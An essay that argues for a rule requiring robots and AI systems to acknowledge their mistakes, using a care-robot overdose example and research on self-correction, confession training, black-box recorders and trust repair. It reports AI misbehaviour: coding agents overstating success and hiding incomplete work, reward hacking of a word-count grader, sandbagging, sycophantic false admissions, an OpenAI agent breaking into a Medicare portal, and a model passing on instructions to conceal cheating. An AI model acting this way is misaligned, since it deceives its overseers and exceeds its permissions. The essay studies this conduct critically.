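A machine can look for mistakes by reviewing its own answers. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, using school maths problems and multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense. Each model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of right answers before and after two rounds of review.

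| Model | Test | First answer | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Maths | 75.9 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | Maths | 95.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | Common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2 | Maths | 62.0 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 | Common sense | 64.0 | 36.5 |

Earlier researchers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of them had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising, which kept it from changing answers that were already right. With that help, GPT-3.5's score on the maths problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. This method wouldn't work in a care home, where people would consult the robot because they didn't already have the correct answer.

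Reviewing answers can do harm when most of them are already right. GPT-4 initially got 191 of 200 maths questions right, so reviewing could spoil 191 right answers but fix only nine wrong ones. After the review, it had 178 right. Having copies of a model criticise one another did not help much either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds got 83.0% of the maths problems right, while a majority vote among the same number of answers got 88.2%.

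Newer models do better, and part of the earlier weakness was not a lack of knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. If the error was "1 + 1 = 3", for example, a model might correct the user but leave its own answer alone. Tsui measured this "blind spot" as:

1 − (success rate with the model's own error) / (success rate with the user's error)

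If a model recovered from 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of the same errors in its own answers, its blind spot would be 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average for 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Models trained to reason at length before answering had little or no blind spot. Tsui thinks this is because their training examples include many corrections, whereas other models learn mostly from polished answers without corrections.

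Tsui points out that the 64.5% applies only to planted errors. When models were shown their own real errors as if someone else had made them, they caught between 4.3% and 10.8%. So it may help a care robot to treat its reading of the chart as another machine's work, but a second reading will probably miss most mistakes. The tablet count works better because it adds new evidence. A smudged lens can hide the decimal point every time the robot looks at the chart, but counting the tablets will still show that nine are missing from the bottle.

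### How many admissions are true

A check that finds real mistakes will also flag some things that were fine. Suppose the robot carries out 1,000 actions and gets 50 of them wrong. Its check catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct actions:

- **Real mistakes flagged:** 80% of 50 = 40
- **Correct actions flagged:** 10% of 950 = 95
- **Total admissions:** 40 + 95 = 135

Only 40 of the 135 admissions, about 30%, are true, and ten real mistakes go unreported. Correct actions outnumber mistakes 19 to 1, so a check that sounds fairly accurate, with only a modest rate of false alarms, still flags more correct actions than mistakes.

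More generally, if a robot gets a share *b* of its actions wrong, and its check catches a share *d* of the errors and wrongly flags a share *f* of the correct actions, the share of its admissions that are true is:

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Catching every error would raise the share of admissions that are true from 30% to only 34%. Reducing false alarms from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 81%. If the robot made fewer mistakes but used the original check, a smaller share of its admissions would be true. At five mistakes in 1,000 actions, the share would be only about 4%, and the nurses might reasonably stop reading the admissions.

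A second check can make the robot's admissions more reliable. If the robot tested each of the 135 flagged actions again with the same accuracy, it would still flag 32 real mistakes and about ten correct actions, so 77% of its admissions would be true. But it would miss 18 mistakes instead of ten. The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. That is nearly true if the robot counts the tablets and then weighs the bottle, but not if it looks at the chart twice through the same dirty lens.

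### Finding the cause

Until somebody finds out why the overdose happened, the robot may give another one at the next round.

Finding the cause of a mistake is harder when several machines share the work, for example when one copies the prescription, another fills the cup and a third carries it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent AI systems and noted what went wrong in each. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method identified the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases but found the step that caused the failure in only 14.2%. Some methods did worse than random guessing.

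All of these methods had access to the logs, so better record-keeping alone would not have solved the problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* also warns against blaming the last visible error, which may just reveal an earlier fault. In the care home, that mistake would mean blaming the machine that carried the cup.

The mistake may have more than one cause. The first machine dropped the decimal point, but the second could have queried a dose ten times the usual one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several plausible explanations, depending on what each part of the system should have done, and proposes listing them all with reasons. A robot's view of its own workings is also imperfect. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that even capable models make measurable errors when modeling themselves. The robot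 should therefore report the dose at once and label its account of the cause as a guess.

### What coding agents report

The best evidence on how current models report their own work comes from coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision. Developers often read only the agent's final report. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 such reports from real sessions against records of what the agents had done, and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support.

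They also studied cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then withdrew it. The agent had overstated its success in 69% of these claims. One user complained about missing database tables. The agent added some code and said the tables would now exist, but the same errors came back. It looked again only after the user objected, and found that its code threw away every instruction for creating the tables. Dealing with such a claim took users another 4.3 messages on average. The agents in these cases admitted their mistakes only after somebody else had noticed them.

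In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review collections of files. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else. Agents still missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention that it had missed files. Claude Opus 5 disclosed that its review was incomplete in 25 of its 61 incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 of 59.

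Nobody had asked these agents to hide anything, and their own logs recorded which files they had opened. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted faults at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

Coding agents' admissions seem fairly reliable. In *AgentSWE* (2026), the records contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed that the work was complete. In another 21 reports, agents admitted failure or only partial success, and the records contradicted none of them. These numbers are small, but they suggest that such agents admit too little, unlike the robot that floods nurses with false alarms.

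### Training a model to confess

One likely reason is that models learn from rewards, and a grader that can't check everything may reward a report that merely sounds successful. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this incentive. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second report, a "confession", when asked for one after its main answer. The confession covers:

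1. the instructions and goals, stated or implied, that the answer should have met
2. whether the answer met each of them, and why
3. any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls

OpenAI scored the main answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, but scored the confession only on honesty. Neither score affected the other. If the model cheated without being caught, it kept the reward for its answer and could earn a second one by admitting what it had done. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in and keep what it gained.

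A model could presumably lie in its confession too, but OpenAI expects the truth to be easier. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of earning the reward, while a trick has a 50% chance. When the model has to confess, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time. But the model can easily prove that it cheated by pointing to the trick. If the grader accepts a true confession 90% of the time, the model is more likely to be rewarded for confessing truthfully than for lying.

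OpenAI tested this idea with a grader that was bad at counting words. One task was to write a letter in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the grader often accepted them. The same grader scored the model's confessions, but these became more honest during training, and by the end the model confessed to nearly all its failures.

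Across tests intended to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of its misbehaviour.

Most of the missed confessions came from confusion, such as the model not realising it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it means that the method would not have caught the overdose. A care robot that thought it had read the chart correctly would list "give the prescribed dose" as a goal and honestly report that it had given that dose. OpenAI also acknowledges that confessions don't prevent misbehaviour, and calls the work a proof of concept.

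In a follow-up with a somewhat improved version of the training, Barak and colleagues found that models became more likely to name their bad behaviour and count it as a failure. Results got worse on one test, in which models were told they would not be deployed if they scored above 50%, to see whether they would deliberately do badly. After training, they often admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer honestly when asked about a problem but not mention one that nobody thought to ask about.

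OpenAI's team ran this follow-up, and no outside group seems to have repeated the experiment. In a related study, *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit factual errors when asked and found that the model also became much more likely to reveal secret instructions.

*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a critical comment on the forum LessWrong, accepts that admissions are probably easy to verify today but doubts that this will last. If a model reports that everything is fine, checking that report is as hard as checking the original work. A care home could therefore learn a lot from a robot's confession that it gave an overdose, but much less from its report that a medication round went well.

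### The ethical black box

After a plane crash, investigators can consult the flight recorder as well as the pilot. In 2017 Alan Winfield, who had tested the rescuing robots, and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" that would do the same job for robots. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) describes a rugged, secure unit that continuously records the robot's sensor data, motor commands and internal state, with times and dates. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) stresses that if the robot has a governor, its internal states should be recorded too, so that an investigator can see why the governor made a wrong decision.

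In the care home, the box could store the picture of the chart, the robot's reading of 50, and the command to release ten tablets. An investigator could then see the decimal point in the picture even if the robot still reported that the dose was right. The record would also help the investigator tell whether the robot had misread the chart or its dispenser had failed.

But the recorder can only store what the sensors pick up. If a smudge hid the decimal point from the camera, the saved picture would show 50 as well, and the investigator would need the pharmacy's records. New data also overwrite old data. An aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds, so if nobody noticed the overdose for two days, the evidence might be gone. Longer storage would make it easier to investigate old mistakes, but would also mean keeping more pictures of residents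 in their rooms.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for such recorders. The standard covers near misses as well as accidents, so it could help people investigate an overdose that did no harm. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated accident with volunteers, one of whom wore a robotic exoskeleton. Others interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the recorder's data to work out what had happened, why, and how to prevent it. The exercise tested how to run an investigation, not whether recorders make robots safer.

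A recorder helps only if somebody reads its records, and few care homes could afford an investigation after every medicine round. Software might do some of the reading. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that compares a coding agent's report with the record of its work. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed errors and false alarms, about 13 points higher than a simpler method in which the same AI model just looked for unfaithful claims. A similar program could compare a care robot's report with its tablet count every evening, whether or not the robot had detected a mistake.

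### Undoing, compensating and changing

Reparation is easiest when the robot can undo the action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for an AI agent to undo an action exactly. The agent must have a full record of how things were before, it must already have permission to put them back without anyone's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change.

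The robot can return the extra tablets to the bottle if it notices them while the cup is still on its tray, but not after the resident has swallowed them. It also can't undo an email that gave her daughter the wrong dose, because deleting the message would not make the daughter forget what she had read.

Undoing one mistake can also cause another. If the robot removes an error from a chart by restoring that morning's copy, it also deletes any allergy note the doctor has added since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on text files and found that restoring a saved copy erased other people's later changes. A method that merged the two versions kept changes made in a separate paragraph, but did not merge them when two people had edited the same text. A robot that finds such a conflict should show both versions to the doctor.

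Many of the tools agents use have effects that are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools on a five-level scale, putting 333 in the safest level and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible. These are draft ratings, and when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI's help, the new ratings matched the old ones only about half the time. Research on how to undo an agent's actions is scarce. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to do it.

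When an action can't be undone, the robot may be able to compensate for it, for example by fetching a nurse to treat the resident. Compensation always leaves something different from before, and Waghmare and Sufi require that difference to be limited and acceptable to whoever has authority over the action. The robot can start compensating on its own, but it can't decide on the resident's behalf that a night in hospital makes up for the mistake.

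The robot should also avoid repeating the mistake. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) proposes that an agent restore an earlier state of its surroundings while keeping what it learned from the mistake. If the care robot reset its memory along with the chart, it would forget the decimal point and might miss it again that evening.

A robot can take some precautions by itself, such as asking a nurse to confirm every dose that has a decimal point. Letting the robot change how it reads charts is riskier, because it could overcorrect and start reading 50 mg as 5.0 mg. The manufacturer can test a change on thousands of old charts first, then install it on every robot with the same fault.

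### Apologies and trust

Reports of mistakes also affect how far people trust a robot. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises to do better in a simulated warehouse where people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that after three mistakes, none of these fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity. What the robot said made a significant difference to trust only after the second mistake. In a university news release, Esterwood says that a robot that has learned from its mistakes may never get the chance to show it.

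People seem to distinguish between feeling better about a robot and believing that it works. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised for staged failures using facial expressions and sound. The apology improved how people felt about the interaction but only partly restored their belief that the robot was reliable. After one failure, 90% of people were willing to let it try again, but only 63% were willing after two.

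More informative explanations can increase trust. In *REX* (2024), people gave higher trust and satisfaction scores to a robot that repaired a problem and explained itself than to one that did neither. This comparison can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair. But explanations that gave reasons for the problem and the repair did better than those that only named the type of problem, which suggests that people value the extra detail.

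But the most truthful admission does not always restore the most trust. Esterwood and Robert's series also found that apologies, denials and promises made people think less of a robot's integrity when it looked human than when it looked like a machine. How honest the robot seemed therefore depended partly on its appearance, which has no bearing on whether its admission was true.

People also care about why a robot failed. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had 82 people play a competitive game with a robot that broke a promise. The robot presented this as a failure of either competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied it. *When Robots Say No* (2025) summarises the findings as showing that an apology can help when people blame the failure on a lack of competence. A company that cared only about trust might therefore have its robots describe every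 failure, even a deliberate one, as an honest mistake.

The best time to apologise may also differ from the best time to report. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016), people decided whether to follow a robot out of an office in a simulated emergency after it had made a mistake. More people followed it if it apologised during the emergency than if it had apologised right after the mistake. But the nurse has to hear about an overdose immediately, whatever this does to her trust. The robot could remind her of it before the next round, when she has to decide whether to let it continue.

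Deliberate deception is harder to put right. Rogers, Webber and Howard compared ways for an AI system to apologise for a lie, using a driving simulation with 341 people online and 20 in person. Rogers told Nanowerk (2023) that in the team's earlier work, people who learned that a robot had lied to them lost trust in it, even if the lie was meant to help them. Calvin would therefore probably have lost trust in Herbie over its kind lies in "Liar!", even if they had done her no other harm. A person who has just learned that a robot sometimes lies may also wonder whether its apology is another lie, which is not a problem for a robot that was only clumsy.

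All these experiments measure whether people trust the robot again, but sometimes people shouldn't. Suppose two care robots each make two mistakes in a week, but the first gave 20 doses and the second gave 2,000. Both could give the same sincere apology, and a nurse who went by the number of mistakes would treat them alike. If each robot also reported how many doses it had given, she could take the first off the medicine round and keep the second.

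## Objections to the rule, and the replies

### The duty belongs to people

The acknowledgement rule begins "A robot must". Robin Murphy, an expert on rescue robots, and David Woods, who studies the safety of automation, think that rules about robots should begin with people. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) sets out the three laws they proposed in place of Asimov's. In substance they run:

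1. A human may not deploy a robot unless the people and the robot together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people as their roles require.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it hands over control smoothly and keeps to the first two laws.

Murphy and Woods complain that Asimov's laws leave safety to the robot. In law a robot is a product, so after an accident people look for whoever set it up wrongly or failed to stop it. People also hold one another accountable by demanding an explanation and imposing consequences if it isn't good enough. A care robot can produce an explanation, but nobody can fine it or strike it off a register. Murphy and Woods aim their own first law at roboticists, and say that some of them would rather ask forgiveness than permission. In 1995, for example, a university team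 set out to cross the United States in a self-driving car without all the necessary permits and had to stop in Kansas.

In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016) similarly object that Asimov's laws treat robots "as if they were people", when any law should apply to the people who design and use them. Of the five principles they drafted at a meeting of two British research councils in 2010, the second is that "Humans, not robots, are responsible agents", and the fifth is that anyone should be able to find out who is responsible for a robot, perhaps from a register like the one for cars. The group also promised to contact journalists who publish mistakes about robots, but they gave robots no duty to report their own mistakes.

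A rule addressed to robots could even do harm by letting people avoid blame. A care home could tell the resident's daughter that the robot had admitted its mistake, without mentioning that the manager had left its lens dirty for a month. Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, points out that replacing human agents with robots may change how people attribute responsibility. Bryson (2017), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, argues that the law should not treat commercially made robots as responsible parties, though she adds that the principles don't cover every conceivable robot.

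But a robot can be given the duty to report a mistake without being held responsible for it. Asimov's fiction already separates the two. Clarke notes that the manufacturer in the stories leases its robots rather than selling them, which makes it fairly easy to say who is liable for any harm. Murphy and Woods's own third law also requires a robot that can detect when a situation is becoming more than it can handle, since otherwise it can't hand over control in time.

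A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows what each kind of duty could have achieved. OpenAI was training and testing an internal model that lacked some of the safeguards of its public products. It gave the model research questions to answer from published statistics, including one about government spending on medicines for skin conditions. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mostly from documents released to parliament:

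- **19 June:** the agent breaks into a statistics portal run by Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieves non-public data.
- **12 August:** by this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of billions of past runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public.
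- **11 September:** almost 36 hours later, staff see the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.

The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email.

People at OpenAI knew about the breach for the 29 days before the email and did not tell the Australians. No rule inside the agent would have changed that. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), he said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information".

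However, OpenAI had not found the breach in the 54 days before that. An agent could have alerted the company in June by reporting, when it finished its task, that it had got into a server without an account. It would have had to count this as a mistake rather than a clever way to get the answer, so OpenAI would have had to specify what to report. Searching for such incidents afterwards is expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts the cost of OpenAI's review at more than US$500,000 a day, and reports that the company has told over 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the email.

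Under laws on reporting, the deadline runs only from when a company learns of an incident. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives a developer 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Once its rules for high-risk systems take effect, the makers of those systems will have at most 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if somebody has died, and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. They may send an incomplete report first.

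A 15-day limit counted from 12 August would have run out two weeks before OpenAI's email. But both laws define incidents mainly by their harm. California's definition is roughly limited to death, injury and catastrophic risk, so it probably wouldn't include a break-in that exposed statistics and hurt nobody. The First Law has the same gap when a robot thinks the overdose it gives is harmless. Australia is considering a reporting law, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

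Murphy and Woods are right about who should answer for mistakes, and the rule would be better addressed to people. It would forbid anyone to deploy a robot that does not report its mistakes, and it would require whoever receives a report to pass it on to those affected within a fixed time. Reporting would then be a design requirement for the robot, like the brakes on a car, though the rule would still depend on someone reading the reports.

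### An apology without regret

Kwon opened his evidence with an apology, and OpenAI had already apologised in writing in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australians could reasonably ask whether the company meant it. That question may not apply to a care robot. An apology expresses regret and accepts blame, so a machine that can do neither does not apologise by saying "I'm sorry".

A harder version of this objection is that an admission is weaker evidence when the speaker loses nothing by making it. People believe a human confession partly because the person stands to lose something, perhaps a job or a friendship. OpenAI's training in confessions deliberately removes the penalty for admissions.

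The reply is that the rule requires a report, not an apology. "I gave her 50 mg at eight o'clock, and the chart lists 5.0" is as useful from a robot as from a nurse, because the doctor's treatment depends on the dose and the time, not on remorse. The robot also doesn't have to lose anything by the admission for it to be believable, since anyone can check it by counting the tablets.

In the Medicare case, the apology can be separated from the information. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and keys. In the later statement, which IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes at length, the company apologised and listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The apology may have mattered more to the public, but only the correction gave the portal's operators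 a reason to change their passwords.

The resident's daughter may also want somebody to face her, accept the blame and promise that things will change. The care home's manager can do that, so the robot's report should lead to a conversation with a person, not replace it.

The robot should also leave out any display of feeling. A robot that sobbed over an overdose might well keep the resident's goodwill, just as the Nao's sobbing saved its tower of cans. The fourth British principle is that nobody should use the illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. Boden and colleagues found this the hardest of the five to word. They allow robots to give an impression of intelligence, provided people can find out what the machine is. A plain "I made a mistake" would meet that condition.

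### Confessing to mistakes it did not make

If people reward a robot for admitting mistakes, it may learn to admit some that it hasn't made. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, reports this behaviour in five early AI assistants, which often apologised and abandoned correct answers when challenged and asked whether they were sure. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. An admission from such a model carries almost no information, because the model would have made it whether or not it was wrong.

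Sharma and colleagues traced part of the cause to how developers train such models. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer, but they are more likely to prefer an answer that matches their own views. The assistants in the study are long out of date, but the incentive to agree with users remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

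A model that changes its answer when challenged is sometimes right to do so. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged three models on questions about mathematics and medicine, and they changed their answers to suit the challenger in 58% of cases. The new answer was right in about 44% of all cases and wrong in about 15%. The 2026 studies of coding agents found nearly the opposite problem, since those agents claimed too much until a user objected. A robot could have both faults, hiding its mistakes until someone complains and then admitting to any error it is accused of.

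False confessions can hurt people. Suppose the robot gives the right dose of 5 mg, a visitor insists that he saw ten tablets, and the robot agrees with him. The nurse may then treat the resident for an overdose that never happened. A technician who mislabelled a bottle could also talk the robot into taking the blame.

As worded, the rule already forbids this, because a robot that withdraws a correct reading claims to know less than it does. A manufacturer can test for false confessions by challenging right and wrong answers equally often, as with these two invented robots:

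| Robot | Wrong answers withdrawn | Right answers withdrawn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| B | 70% | 5% | 65 points |

Robot A admits more of its mistakes and seems humbler. But when it withdraws an answer, the nurse learns almost nothing, whereas a withdrawal by robot B is a good reason to check the answer.

In a real care home, people challenge a robot's wrong answers more often than its right ones. An experienced nurse who questions a dose usually has good reason, so the robot should give her doubt some weight as evidence. Under the rule, it can stop giving the tablets when she tells it to and still report that it reads the chart as 5.0 mg. No wording of the rule can remove the commercial temptation to sell robot A, because customers enjoy being agreed with and may choose it.

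### Warnings that nobody reads

The easiest way to obey a duty to admit ignorance is to attach a warning to everything. Food companies protect themselves this way when they print "may contain nuts" on products that almost certainly don't, and people with allergies learn to ignore the warning.

A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the safety alerts they saw when prescribing drugs by computer. A robot that asked for confirmation too often could create the same problem. Suppose it gives 200 doses a day in a nursing home and misreads one chart every 50 days. If it asked the nurse to confirm every dose, she would answer 10,000 questions for each misreading, and at 20 seconds each, they would take her over an hour a day. She would soon press "confirm" without looking, and the home would be worse off than before because everyone would assume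 she was checking the doses.

A robot that queries every dose also breaks the rule, because it claims to doubt charts it can read well. If it queried only the two least certain readings each day, the nurse would spend 40 seconds on them and would probably read them properly. The robot would then miss some misreadings, and somebody has to decide how many would justify an hour of the nurse's time.

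Reports of mistakes need sorting as well, since no nurse wants a call about every dropped spoon. OpenAI now sorts reports about its own models. Under OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, announced on 16 September 2026, the company investigates cases in which a model behaves in ways nobody intended and decides which to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* gives the targets: six business days for cases that are ready to disclose, and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and these include cases in which OpenAI may have to notify somebody outside the company. The people with most reason to want a report could therefore wait longest for it. (Kwon told the inquiry three weeks later that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately.)

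Sorting mistakes also makes it easy to decide that one doesn't count. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later explained that it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes a statement in which OpenAI added that there was no clear standard for reporting such things. A care robot that sorted its mistakes this way could leave the overdose unreported because it judged it harmless and similar to last month's.

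Sorting mistakes by type in advance would be safer than letting the robot predict which ones matter. The robot could report any mismatch in a dose to the nurse at once and record a dropped cup in an evening log. Some reports would still interrupt her needlessly, for instance when a tablet had merely rolled under the trolley.

### One more rule with the same defect

Clarke would not expect any added law to make the other three work. After going through Asimov's stories, he concluded that they disprove Asimov's starting idea, that a set of rules can reliably constrain robots. He reached this view partly by trying to complete the set himself. He added one law that a robot may act only if the laws govern its actions, another that it must perform the duties it was programmed for, and a third that it may not help to make a robot that is free of the laws. Each filled a gap but brought new terms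 to interpret, and Clarke took the need for these extra laws as a warning. The acknowledgement rule also brings new terms to interpret, namely "mistake", "good reason" and "reasonable checks".

The stories also suggest how this rule might go wrong. In *The Naked Sun*, household robots remove important evidence from a murder scene because nobody thought to order them to preserve it. A care robot with a duty to correct its mistakes might likewise wash the cup that showed what the resident had taken. In "Risk", a character explains that one can give the order "Find out what's wrong" only to a man, because nobody can give precise instructions for finding an unknown flaw. A robot that must check its own work has been given much the same order.

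But the acknowledgement rule is meant to expose failures of the other rules. When the First Law fails, a robot may hurt somebody without anyone finding out why, and then do it again. If the acknowledgement rule exposes even some of these failures, people can repair the robot, so the rule can be useful without being reliable. Clarke himself recommends a second layer of controls to audit the first. The rule is also easier to test than the First Law, because an inspector can put the wrong number of tablets in 50 bottles but can't endanger 50 residents.

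The rejoinder is that a robot can be wrong about being wrong. Let *s* be the share of its mistakes whose cause also blinds its checks, as a smudged lens might, and let *m* be the share of the remaining mistakes that the checks miss anyway. The share that goes unreported is then:

*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

If the checks miss 10% of the mistakes they could detect, the result depends almost entirely on *s*:

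| Mistakes that also blind the checks | Mistakes unreported |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 28% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 91% |

An inspector's 50 bottles could give a flattering result here, because a miscounted bottle tests the robot's checks without smudging its lens.

A robot may also detect a mistake and conceal it. OpenAI's first six reports under its new framework describe models that hid mistakes from users. In one case, according to The Business Times, during training an unreleased model passed on instructions to ignore OpenAI's rules and conceal any cheating. These cases show that whatever leads a model to break one rule can also lead it to break the rule on acknowledging error, though OpenAI warns that individual cases don't show how common such behaviour is.

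Adding people to check the robot helps only if they don't share a reason to keep quiet. In Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War", which Clarke summarises, a giant computer receives poor data during a war and processes it unreliably. The managers responsible each adjust the figures or the processing by intuition and, to protect morale, don't tell anyone, even each other. The director doesn't know about these changes, but he doesn't much trust the machine and relies on his own judgement.

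A second robot to report on the first would need a third to report on it, and so on. The practical place to stop is a simple check with few ways to fail, such as a scale under the tablet bottle, which doesn't rely on the robot's lens. It could send the nurse a reading at the same time every evening, so she would notice if it broke. If this reduced the share of mistakes that no check can detect from 90% to 20%, the share that went unreported would fall from 91% to 28%. That is still far short of the reliable constraint Clarke was looking for. The scale also wouldn't reveal an error if somebody had copied the same wrong dose onto both the chart and the bottle, because the robot would have given the amount it was told to give.
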